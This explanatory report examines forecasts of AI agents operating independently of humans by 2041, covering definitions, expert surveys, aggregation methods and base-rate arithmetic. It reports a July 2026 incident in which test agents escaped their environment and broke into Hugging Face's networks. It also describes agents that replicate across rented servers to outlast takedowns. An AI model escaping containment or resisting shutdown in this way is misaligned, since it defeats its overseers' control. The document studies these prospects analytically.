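# Forecasting Independent AI Agents Within Fifteen Years: The Estimates, the Reasoning and Their Calibration

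## What an independent AI agent is and what a 70% forecast claims

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as browsing the web, running code, sending messages and making payments. For nearly every such agent, a person or company starts it, tells it what to do, pays for the computers it runs on and can switch it off. An independent AI agent is one that keeps operating and choosing its actions without a human directing, funding or hosting it. Some people think such agents are likely to exist within fifteen years, while others give comparable events less than one chance in ten.

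An illustrative forecast, not taken from any particular source, gives a 70% chance that AI agents independent of human direction will emerge within fifteen years. Counted from October 2026, that period ends in October 2041. Nobody could score the forecast then as it is worded, because reasonable people would disagree about what "agent", "independent" and "emerge" mean.

Agency comes in degrees. Mitchell and colleagues, in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), place it on a sliding scale and blame some of the public confusion about agents on writing that ignores differences of degree. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), report that the field has no standard way to classify or measure an agent's independence, which they call autonomy. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, taxonomies already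 include fully autonomous agents, but none is in operation.

The word "emerge" leaves it unclear whether agents released on purpose count. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes economies of AI agents that arise spontaneously from those that people set up on purpose, and the same distinction applies to a single agent. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, expects the first agents without owners to escape during a company's training or testing, escape from ordinary commercial use, or be released deliberately. He says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release them. If "emerge" covers only what nobody planned, those releases would not count, and the probability ought to be lower.

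### Four meanings of "independent"

The least demanding meaning of "independent" is task autonomy, in which the agent completes long tasks without help but a human still sets the task and pays for the computing. Such agents already exist. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to OpenClaw, an agent program that works for long stretches with little human intervention, and to an Anthropic project in which agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler with minimal guidance. It is also easy to make checkable forecasts about task autonomy. *AI and Its Consequences* gave a 90% chance that, by the end of March 2027, AI agents would do software tasks that take humans eight hours or more, at a 50% success rate. This was to be judged by similar public evaluations or by those of METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI systems can complete. METR's figures passed eight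 hours in early 2026. If task autonomy is all that "independent" means, 70% by 2041 is much too low.

A self-sovereign agent has to keep itself running. Qu and colleagues define it by four properties:

- Operational independence: it performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires and spends enough money, computing credit or paid services to sustain itself without a fixed human sponsor.
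- Persistence: it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

They treat self-sovereignty as a ladder, on which each level adds something to the one below.

| Level | What the agent adds | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Uses tools and carries out long tasks | The sponsor ends the process or revokes its credentials |
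| 2. Economically self-sustained | Holds funds and earns at least its running costs | The host shuts down the one machine or account it runs on |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rents new machines, transfers its keys and memory, and resumes there | Takedowns that outpace its copying, or a change in conditions that ends its income |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revises, tests and deploys its own strategies and code | No single company or authority acting alone |

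Qu and colleagues consider only agents that pursue a high-level objective set by the developer, such as survival or steady revenue, and never rewrite it. Such an agent might keep pursuing that objective for years after the developer has lost interest in it. Ball, who borrows the term and the four properties, describes operational independence as the system's ability to decide what it wants to do, which goes well beyond working unsupervised. Two people who forecast "self-sovereign AI" and cite the same paper could therefore be predicting different events.

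Ball's gloss adds something close to what Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls a free agent, which is an AI system with no defined role or explicit instructions that pursues its own goals and interests under little direct oversight. It might trade on its own account, form relationships or argue for its own rights. Shiller, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, writes that no true free agents exist, since all AI systems remain under human control and serve human purposes. He mentions experiments in which people gave an AI a broad goal, such as making money, without saying how to reach it, but he counts these only as first steps. For his purposes, a system has goals if it seems to have them and they seem to stay the same over time. This test at least gives a judge something to observe, and it avoids a sceptic's possible objection that an AI system's goals all come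 from training and so are not its own.

A self-sufficient AI population is by far the hardest event on the list. Ajeya Cotra defined it in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they would need to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. A self-sovereign agent that rents a server with its earnings falls far short of this, because people still run the data centre and repair the power lines. Cotra still thinks a self-sufficient population is more likely than not within ten years.

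These definitions can be roughly ranked by difficulty, but meeting one doesn't logically imply meeting another. A hobbyist could host a free agent at home and pay its electricity bill, and the agent would have its own goals without being self-sovereign. Cotra's definition concerns what would happen if people vanished, so a self-sufficient population of AIs could exist while people still own it and give it orders. A forecaster who says 70% therefore has to specify the event, because the probability of one doesn't directly give the probability of another.

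### Rogue agents and artificial general intelligence

A rogue agent acts against the wishes of those responsible for it, and Ball insists that this is different from being self-sovereign. News reports of AI systems misbehaving can therefore be mistaken for evidence of independence. His example is the July 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI exploited flaws in their testing environment, reached the open internet and entered the networks of the AI company Hugging Face, without any human knowing or approving. Those agents were rogue, but Ball says they "were not truly sovereign". Their weights, the numbers that make up the model, stayed on OpenAI's computers, where somebody could have cut the power, and the agents did not copy themselves or look for computing power elsewhere.

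An agent can also be self-sovereign without being rogue, if it has no owner and covers its costs by selling honest work. Ball expects some agents to operate this way, and he opposes a full ban partly because it would push them into crime. Any forecast that required only one serious rogue incident came true in July 2026. That incident gave less support to forecasts about self-sovereign agents. It showed that agents can escape a testing environment, but provided little evidence about whether they can earn money or survive a shutdown.

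A forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) also differs from a forecast of independent agents. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so autonomy is part of the definition. Forecasts often combine autonomy and superior ability too. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) that AIs would become "fully autonomous agents that are better than humans at everything" by about the end of 2027. AIs could become fully autonomous without being better than humans at everything, or the reverse, so these are two separate predictions.

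An AI agent's autonomy can vary separately from its capability. Feng and colleagues, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), describe autonomy as a design decision in which the developer chooses how much the user has to be involved. Their example is an agent asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. They describe five versions of it that differ in the user's role while the model's capability stays fixed. The governance scheme in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise rates what an agent can technically do on one scale and what an organisation allows it to do on another. A very capable system might therefore work under close supervision for decades, while a much weaker one might become independent. A self-sovereign agent only has to bring in enough money, through work or fraud, to cover its running costs, which doesn't require outperforming humans at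 most work.

*Defining AI Agents* notes that researchers who grade AI systems by generality expect higher levels of autonomy to become available as capabilities grow. A smarter agent can also presumably earn money and hide more easily. AGI should therefore make independent agents more likely, though the two are separate events. As an illustration, someone might give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2041, and give independent agents a 50% chance if it arrives and a 10% chance if it does not. Their overall probability for independent agents should then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

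### Writing the event down

The wording must also distinguish between what an AI system can do and what it actually does. *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024), a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, concerns what a model could do, which a laboratory test might settle. *AI Warning Signs*, on the play-money market Manifold, follows another Metaculus question, on whether an AI system will actually copy itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030. An ability can go unused for years because nobody deploys the system in the right way or because somebody stops it. Cotra deliberately includes this distinction in her definition of a self-sufficient AI population, so AI systems able to run a power plant don't qualify while humans still do the job.

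The other distinction is between one instance and a lasting population. An agent that runs unattended for a weekend and then crashes is independent only in a weak sense. From level 3 of the ladder upwards, a lineage of copies persists, though any one copy may disappear.

The rules of the Manifold market show how much detail is needed to define a related event. At least 10 of the 50 devices must belong to someone other than the owner of the rest. At least one copy must be running and make further copies itself, so a single system that scatters dormant files does not qualify. The spread still counts if a victim clicks a malicious link, but not if the system needs a human operator's signal to keep spreading. Accidental and deliberate releases both count. Yet the rules include no minimum lifetime and no condition about money, so a worm that spread on stolen machines and died within a day would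 resolve the market as yes while providing little evidence about self-sovereignty.

Some prediction markets rely on interested parties to judge the outcome, so they partly measure what companies choose to announce. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that models able to "replicate and survive in the wild" could arrive "anywhere from 2025 to 2028". Manifold's *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates* could resolve yes only if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claimed that models had met this condition.

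Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. For the self-sovereign sense of the example claim, they might read as follows.

1. An AI system, or a lineage of copies descended from one system, operates for 365 consecutive days ending no later than 7 October 2041.
2. During those days no human or organisation funds it, hosts it as a favour or instructs it. Customers who buy its services are not funding it, and a company that rents it computers at the normal price is not hosting it as a favour.
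3. Two credible investigations, independent of each other and of the developer, publish evidence for points 1 and 2 by 7 October 2042.

These rules count an accidental escape and a deliberate release alike. They also shorten the window, because an agent that starts its year after October 2040 comes too late. And they leave plenty to argue about:

- *Savings.* A developer gives the agent enough money for two years and walks away. Nobody funds it during the 365 days, but it has earned nothing. Gifts from admirers raise a similar problem, since it is unclear whether a donor is a sponsor.
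- *Customers.* A client who orders a poster tells the agent what to draw. If that is an instruction, no working agent can pass, and if it is not, a single loyal client could direct the agent for the whole year.
- *Unused control.* Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which all copies share one wallet with the developer, who could stop them by withdrawing the money. Suppose he never does. The agent passes, although a human has held the off switch all along.
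- *Stolen computing.* A hacked company hosts the agent without knowing it and pays the electricity bill. Rule 2 could go either way.
- *Rented intelligence.* The agent's program may sit on many servers while its language model runs at one commercial provider. The rules allow this. Ball would not, since for him the weights of a sovereign agent reside in no single place where a human could pull the plug.
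- *Secrecy.* An agent that hides well enough has no investigators, and the question resolves as no even though the event has happened.

More rules could close most of these gaps, but not the one left by secrecy. The criteria would still count only independence that someone detects, which is somewhat less probable than independence itself. The rules also don't cover the agent's goals, so Shiller's free agent would need separate criteria, probably based on a record of the agent rejecting its developer's objective in favour of another.

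### What the number means

A forecaster who accepts those criteria and still says 70% is stating a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something given what they know. It can't be a frequency, because the period from 2026 to 2041 happens only once. Ignoring interest, the forecaster would consider $70 a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Two people can hold different subjective probabilities for the same event without either making a mistake in logic.

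An event can't be more probable than a broader one that contains it, so anyone who gives 70% to a level 4 agent must give at least 70% to an agent that reaches level 2 or higher. A single outcome can't prove a 70% forecast right or wrong. If no independent agent has appeared by October 2041, a forecaster who gave 70% can say that the 30% outcome happened, and may be right. Calibration can be checked only over many forecasts, by seeing whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen.

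A total for fifteen years also implies something about each year. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose for simplicity that it is the same every year, and call it *h*. The chance of getting through fifteen years without the event is then (1 − *h*)^15. For a forecaster at 70% this must equal 0.30, so

*h* = 1 − 0.30^(1/15) ≈ 0.077,

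or about 7.7% a year. Dividing 70% by 15 would give 4.7%, which is too low, because the later years count only if the earlier ones have passed without the event. The median, the point by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, comes where (1 − *h*)^*t* falls to one half. That is after about 8.6 years, in the first half of 2035. A person who says "70% within fifteen years" and assumes a constant hazard is therefore also saying "about even odds by the middle of 2035", which sounds a good deal bolder.

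The same assumption determines how the forecast should change as time passes without the event. After five years, ten remain, and the chance that it happens in them is 1 − (1 − 0.077)^10, or about 55%. The forecast falls because less time remains, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new and has not changed their mind about AI. The table compares this with a forecaster who starts at 10%, which implies a constant hazard of 0.7% a year.

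| Date, if the event has not happened | Chance by October 2041, starting from 70% | Chance by October 2041, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 70% | 10% |
| October 2031 | 55% | 6.8% |
| October 2036 | 33% | 3.5% |
| October 2040 | 7.7% | 0.7% |

The two forecasters' yearly rates differ by a factor of eleven. The sample criteria change the arithmetic slightly. If no agent has yet begun its 365 days, a successful run must start within the next fourteen years, so a total of 70% requires a hazard of 8.2% a year over that period.

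A constant hazard suits events whose causes stay much the same from year to year, and few people think of AI that way. Someone who expects agents to become steadily more capable will want a hazard that rises. If it starts at zero and grows in a straight line, with the total still at 70%, the median shifts later, to about 11.4 years, or early 2038. The chance of the event in the first five years drops from 33% to about 13%, and a forecaster who has not seen the event by October 2031 should still give it a 66% chance in the remaining ten years. Expected new laws or better defences could instead make the hazard fall over time. If a forecaster states only the 70%, readers can't tell whether five years without the event should lower the forecast to 55% or barely change it.

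## Estimates from surveys, forecasting platforms and individuals

Most published numbers about the future of AI come from asking people. Someone chooses an event and a group of people to ask, turns each answer into a probability or a date, and combines the results into one figure. Some of these choices can change that figure by decades.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, which collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, summarises the fourth round, which researchers answered in December 2024. AI Impacts published those results only in September 2026.

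### Turning answers into one figure

AI Impacts asks about dates in two formats. In the fixed-years format, respondents give the probability that an event will happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give the number of years until the probability reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Both formats give three points on a curve that starts near zero and rises with time. A perfectly consistent person's answers would lie on the same curve in both formats.

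Survey respondents gave earlier dates for high-level machine intelligence when asked in what year it would reach a given probability than when asked how probable it was by a given year. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of these two formats and defined the event as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Counting from 2023, the fixed-probabilities group reached even odds after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-years group after 34 years, in 2057. A fifteen-year forecast made today ends in 2041, so the event looks more likely than not before the deadline only under the fixed-probabilities format. Earlier rounds of the survey showed a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate and give the two equal weight.

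The analysts then estimate the probabilities for the years between the three points, using a procedure described in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). They fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This curve has only two adjustable numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches along the time axis, so it usually matches the three points approximately. They average all the curves year by year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%. They treat an answer of "never" as 100 million years, which adds a curve close to zero to the average.

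Probabilities can be combined in several ways. Suppose five forecasters give an event 2%, 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. The median is the middle answer, 30%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, 40%. The geometric mean of odds first converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 0.02, 0.11, 0.43, 2.33 and 9. Multiplying these, taking the fifth root and converting back to a probability gives 31%. The second column below shows the results if the most sceptical forecaster says 0.1% instead of 2%.

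| Rule | Lowest answer 2% | Lowest answer 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Arithmetic mean | 40% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 31% | 20% |

The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are, so careless respondents distort it less, but it also discards information from well-informed outliers. The arithmetic mean is the probability you would hold if you picked one forecaster at random and believed them. It changes little if a forecaster answers 0.1% instead of 2%, although 2% is about twenty times as high.

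The geometric mean of odds does reflect it. Also, if a new fact doubles everyone's odds, the merged odds double too, so it makes no difference whether people update before or after merging. Its weakness is that a single answer of exactly zero makes the merged estimate zero. If two people give independent agents probabilities of 70% and 10%, the median and the arithmetic mean are both 40%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 34%.

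### Estimates for each meaning of independence

There is plenty of survey evidence on task autonomy, but most of it is out of date. Grace and colleagues asked when AI could do 39 tasks, some of them "without more input from humans", such as building a website that takes payments or patching a security flaw in widely used software. About 250 people judged each task. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year if it chose to, so the dates don't depend on anyone deploying the system. Agents now work for hours without help, so these forecasts are of little use for predicting what agents will do by 2041.

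The same survey included questions about the year 2043 that are more directly relevant to free agents and rogue agents. Between 649 and 667 people judged how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art AI systems would then have each of eleven traits. Most thought it likely or very likely that some would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals" (82.3%) and "frequently behave in ways that are surprising to humans" (69.1%). Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below "even chance" (40% to 60%).

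A system could show these traits without being independent. It can find an unexpected route to a goal that a human set, and an agent that grabs extra permissions to finish its assigned work is attaining power of a sort. Still, "at least some" systems is a low bar, and the date is two years after the fifteen-year window closes. If the typical researcher puts even that below 40%, the same person is unlikely to give 70% to a free agent that gathers resources for its own ends by 2041. Respondents reached no consensus, with no more than 55% choosing "very likely" for any trait and no more than 55% choosing "very unlikely".

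Shiller projects between zero and about 12.6 million free agents by 2050. His median projections for all kinds of what he calls digital minds, which are AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence, add up to 1.34 billion in that year. For each possible use of digital minds, he estimates when the first viable product will appear, how many potential customers it has and how fast they will adopt it. A model then turns these guesses into yearly numbers, with a mean, a median and a range meant to cover 95% of the estimates.

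Shiller expects few free agents because nobody has a clear reason to build them and because unpredictable actors would threaten safety and stability, though some people will want to build them anyway. Estimating from demand is sensible for sales of virtual friends or robot pets, but it suits free agents badly. Shiller concedes that his model doesn't capture the possibility that, without regulation, some free agents might reproduce, which could lead to very large numbers. The model also omits agents that escape, because they have no customers.

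A forecast of the number of agents can't be read as a probability either. To use invented figures, an average of two million could mean that two million agents are nearly certain to exist, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of twenty million and otherwise none. The probability that any free agents will exist is very different in the two cases.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives probabilities for a related development, the creation of digital minds, which it defines as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate among 67 people with relevant expertise was 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. These are not estimates for independent agents, because a system could be conscious but work only for its owner, or pay for its own servers without being conscious.

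Many more people have forecast AGI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. That wave used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus runs questions with other definitions, one for "weakly general" AI and another for the first general AI system, and each has attracted well over a thousand forecasters.

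Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. The Romanian site Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 22.3% of them think AGI already exists, 24.3% expect it within two years and 19.4% expect it in three to five years.

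| Event | When people answered | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task autonomy** | | | |
| AI able to build a payment website unaided (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | At least 50% by 2028 | About 250 |
| **Self-sovereign agent** | | | |
| Models able to "replicate and survive in the wild" (Amodei) | No later than 2025 | Could arrive 2025–2028, no probability | 1 |
| **Free agent** | | | |
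| Number of free agents (Shiller) | Late 2025 | Zero to 12.6 million by 2050 | 1 |
| Some systems "take actions to attain power" (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Median below 40% for 2043 | 649–667 |
| **Self-sufficient AI population** | | | |
| AI able to outlast humanity (Cotra) | January 2026 | Above 50% within ten years | 1 |
| **Related events** | | | |
| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 1,714 |
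| High-level machine intelligence (Portfolio) | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | 1,580 in the whole survey |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) | Panel |
| "Weakly general" AI (Metaculus) | July 2026 | August 2028 | About 1,800 |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | July 2026 | October 2032 | About 1,900 |
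| AI fit for 90% of knowledge-work jobs (Astral Codex Ten) | Undated | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | 1 |
| Digital minds with experience (*Futures with Digital Minds*) | 2025 | 40% by 2040 | 67 |
| AGI (Cybernews, in Playtech) | October 2026 | 66% say now or within five years | 103 |

The large groups of forecasters answered questions about AGI, single tasks or power-seeking, none of which is the same as independence. The estimates in the self-sovereign and self-sufficient rows come from one person each, and one of those people gave no probability. There is therefore no expert consensus to support a 70% forecast of a self-sovereign agent by 2041, or to contradict a 5% one.

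Even the AGI rows need some arithmetic to be comparable. The LEAP experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they give an 80% chance. Their unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and their probability for 2041 must be lower. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave close to even odds for 2041, using a definition that also covers physical tasks. Linear interpolation between the Astral Codex Ten figures for 2034 and 2045 gives about 66% for 2041. The Cybernews figure is the share of people who hold a view, however confidently, rather than a probability.

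Astral Codex Ten also separates the arrival of a capable AI from its use. It gives only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, because companies have to get past regulation and train the systems for particular jobs. An agent without an owner would face some of the same obstacles, but it would need only a handful of paying customers, not adoption across half the economy.

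The dissenters mostly doubt the capability itself. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the probability that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are skilled generalists. In LEAP's 2026 results, however, the superforecasters expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did.

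### How wording moves the date

AI Impacts also asks about human-level performance across occupations rather than tasks. It defines "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, respondents gave even odds of this by 2116, compared with 2047 for tasks. In the fourth round, the gap narrowed only from 69 years to 56, with dates of 2098 for occupations and 2042 for tasks.

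This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so anyone who gives the first event a 50% chance by 2047 should give the second at least 50% by then. The group's answers were inconsistent as a whole, though no single respondent need have contradicted themselves, because the survey put the two questions to different people.

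Grace and colleagues can't say what causes the gap. They point to several differences between the questions:

- Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- People who get the question about occupations first date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Working through hard cases may make the whole project look slower.
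- Some may picture physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may date the moment when employers actually switch to machines, although both questions say "Think feasibility, not adoption".

The last of these would matter most for independent agents. Someone asked about "AI agents that operate without humans" might give a date for the first laboratory demonstration, the first escaped agent or a world full of such agents, and careful instructions may not prevent these different readings.

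Examples in a question can have an even larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to human existence. Their estimates fell by a factor close to a million when the question included sample odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their answers may change less. But many people have no settled opinion about an event as unfamiliar as a self-sovereign agent, and they would probably give a lower estimate if the question mentioned lottery wins than if it mentioned the Hugging Face break-in.

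Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, agree that unclear definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI. They don't think definitions explain all of it, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Resolution criteria of the kind set out earlier would therefore narrow the gap between the 70% camp and the 10% camp, but much of it would probably remain. (Language models wrote most of the report's text, and its human authors directed and checked their work.)

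### Who answers and what they gain

A survey can also mislead if it asks the wrong people or if those who respond are unrepresentative. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The wording differed slightly and the surveys were two years apart, but much of the difference probably reflects who chooses to attend such an event.

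Critics suspect a milder version of this in the AI Impacts surveys, because only 15% of those invited took part in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 15% is normal or good for a mailing of that size, and that a comparable survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so few people could have joined because they were worried about extinction. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. By comparison, 231 of 328 participants answered the questions on AGI by 2040 in a canvassing of experts by Imagining the Digital Future, a centre at Elon University.

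Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise an alarm, yet their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. This largely resolves the concern that alarmed researchers skewed the extinction estimate. It is less informative about the date estimates, where the known biases point in a different direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. A sample that represented them proportionally would give a somewhat earlier date.

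Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey also think the fourth round's mailing list probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. If company researchers also expect earlier dates, a fuller sample would again move the estimate earlier.

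It might not then be more accurate, because employees and executives have reasons to lean towards early dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei at Davos predicting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. A company that needs investors benefits when they believe such a forecast. Company heads do, however, see unreleased systems and internal results that outsiders don't. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as real evidence because investors lose money if they are wrong. But investors in AI companies are betting on sales, and obedient AI workers would repay them at least as well as independent ones.

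The survey respondents have weaker incentives of every kind. In 2023 each could claim $50 for taking part, however carefully they answered, and nobody will pay them more in 2047 if they turn out to be right. The payment helps attract people without strong opinions, which reduces selection bias, but it can't make them think harder. Some critics suspect that AI Impacts leans towards alarming results to please its funders. Grace replies that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias.

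The respondents know how to build AI systems, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make them good at predicting when things will happen. To forecast a self-sovereign agent, they would also need opinions on payment fraud, hosting companies and the police. Grace doesn't consider the forecasts highly reliable, but she still defends asking for them. She argues that governments already rely on some guess about the future, and that the rough guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever is in charge.

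### Forecasters who read one another

Averaging many forecasts helps only if the forecasters make different mistakes. If they all read the same blogs and look at the same graphs, they err in the same direction, and averaging can't remove the error. Suppose the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *n* forecasts is then only as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) forecasts with unrelated errors. With an illustrative *ρ* of 0.3, the average forecast of the 1,714 researchers who estimated in 2023 when high-level machine intelligence would arrive would be about as accurate as the average of three independent forecasts.

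Nobody knows how correlated the estimates are, but some shared sources are easy to find. The AI Impacts invitation links to earlier surveys, so respondents can see what their colleagues said before they answer. The Astral Codex Ten forecast relies on METR's measurements of task length and refers to modelling by the AI Futures Project. Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. But these methods are less independent than they suggest. When survey respondents and market traders have both seen the METR graph, treating their forecasts as separate evidence partly counts the same data twice.

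In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning, and revise their answers over several rounds, so that they can learn from each other without simply following the crowd. MIT researchers used it with 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, as IDM reports in *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a famous colleague, but the final answers still aren't independent. By the third round everyone has read the same arguments, and a persuasive mistake can spread as easily as a good point. Comparing the first-round answers with the final ones would show how much of any agreement existed before the experts read each other's reasoning.

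## Extrapolating from base rates and capability trends

Forecasters can also extrapolate from the past instead of asking people for their opinions. They can start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, or extend a trend in what AI systems can do.

### Laplace's rule and the start date

Nobody has yet documented a self-sovereign agent, so dividing the number of events by the number of years gives a yearly chance of zero. By that reasoning, nothing new could ever happen. A rule developed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century avoids this problem. It starts with every yearly chance between 0 and 1 being equally likely, then lowers the estimate with each year that passes without the event.

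After *n* such years, the chance that the event happens in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2), so the chance that it doesn't is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For the following year the chance that it doesn't is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. Multiplying *m* of these fractions cancels everything except (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance that the event happens within *m* more years is therefore

*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

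If the count starts in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop founded AI research, *n* is 70 and the chance of an independent agent within fifteen years is 15/86, or about 17%. If it starts in 2023, when agents built on language models appeared, *n* is 3 and the chance is 15/19, or about 79%. The calculations differ only in how many years of failure they include, but the first result is close to the sceptics' estimates and the second is above the 70% forecast.

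Both start dates are questionable. A count from 1956 includes decades in which no computer could have run such an agent, and those failures are weak evidence about the 2030s. But people choose 2023 because something impressive happened then, and a person who restarts the count after every advance never accumulates enough failures to lower the estimate. Anyone who had restarted it in 1966, when the chatbot ELIZA appeared, would have estimated a 94% chance of such an agent by 1981. The count has to begin in 2021 to give 70% today, and in 1892 to give 10%.

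### Semi-informative priors

Much of the trouble comes from Laplace's starting assumption, which gives even odds that the event happens in the very first year. That is absurd for a technology nobody knows how to build. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed semi-informative priors in 2021 as a remedy. He kept Laplace's way of updating but replaced the even odds with a first-trial probability, *f*, which he estimated from comparable efforts, such as ambitious technologies that a serious research field had set out to develop. The formula becomes

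*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1),

which is the same as Laplace's when *f* is one half. Davidson was forecasting AGI. For yearly trials he favoured values of *f* between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central choice. The table borrows those values for independent agents, as an illustration.

| First-trial probability | Chance within fifteen years, counting from 1956 | Chance within fifteen years, counting from 2023 |
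|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 17% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.2% | 12.8% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 1.5% |

When the first-trial probability, *f*, is low, the start date hardly matters, because three or seventy failures are few compared with the hundreds already expected. People must then argue about which projects are comparable, but they can at least look at history to decide. Someone who thinks independent agents are much easier to build than AGI will want a higher *f*. But to reach 70% when counting from 2023, *f* would have to be about 23%, more than twenty times Davidson's highest value.

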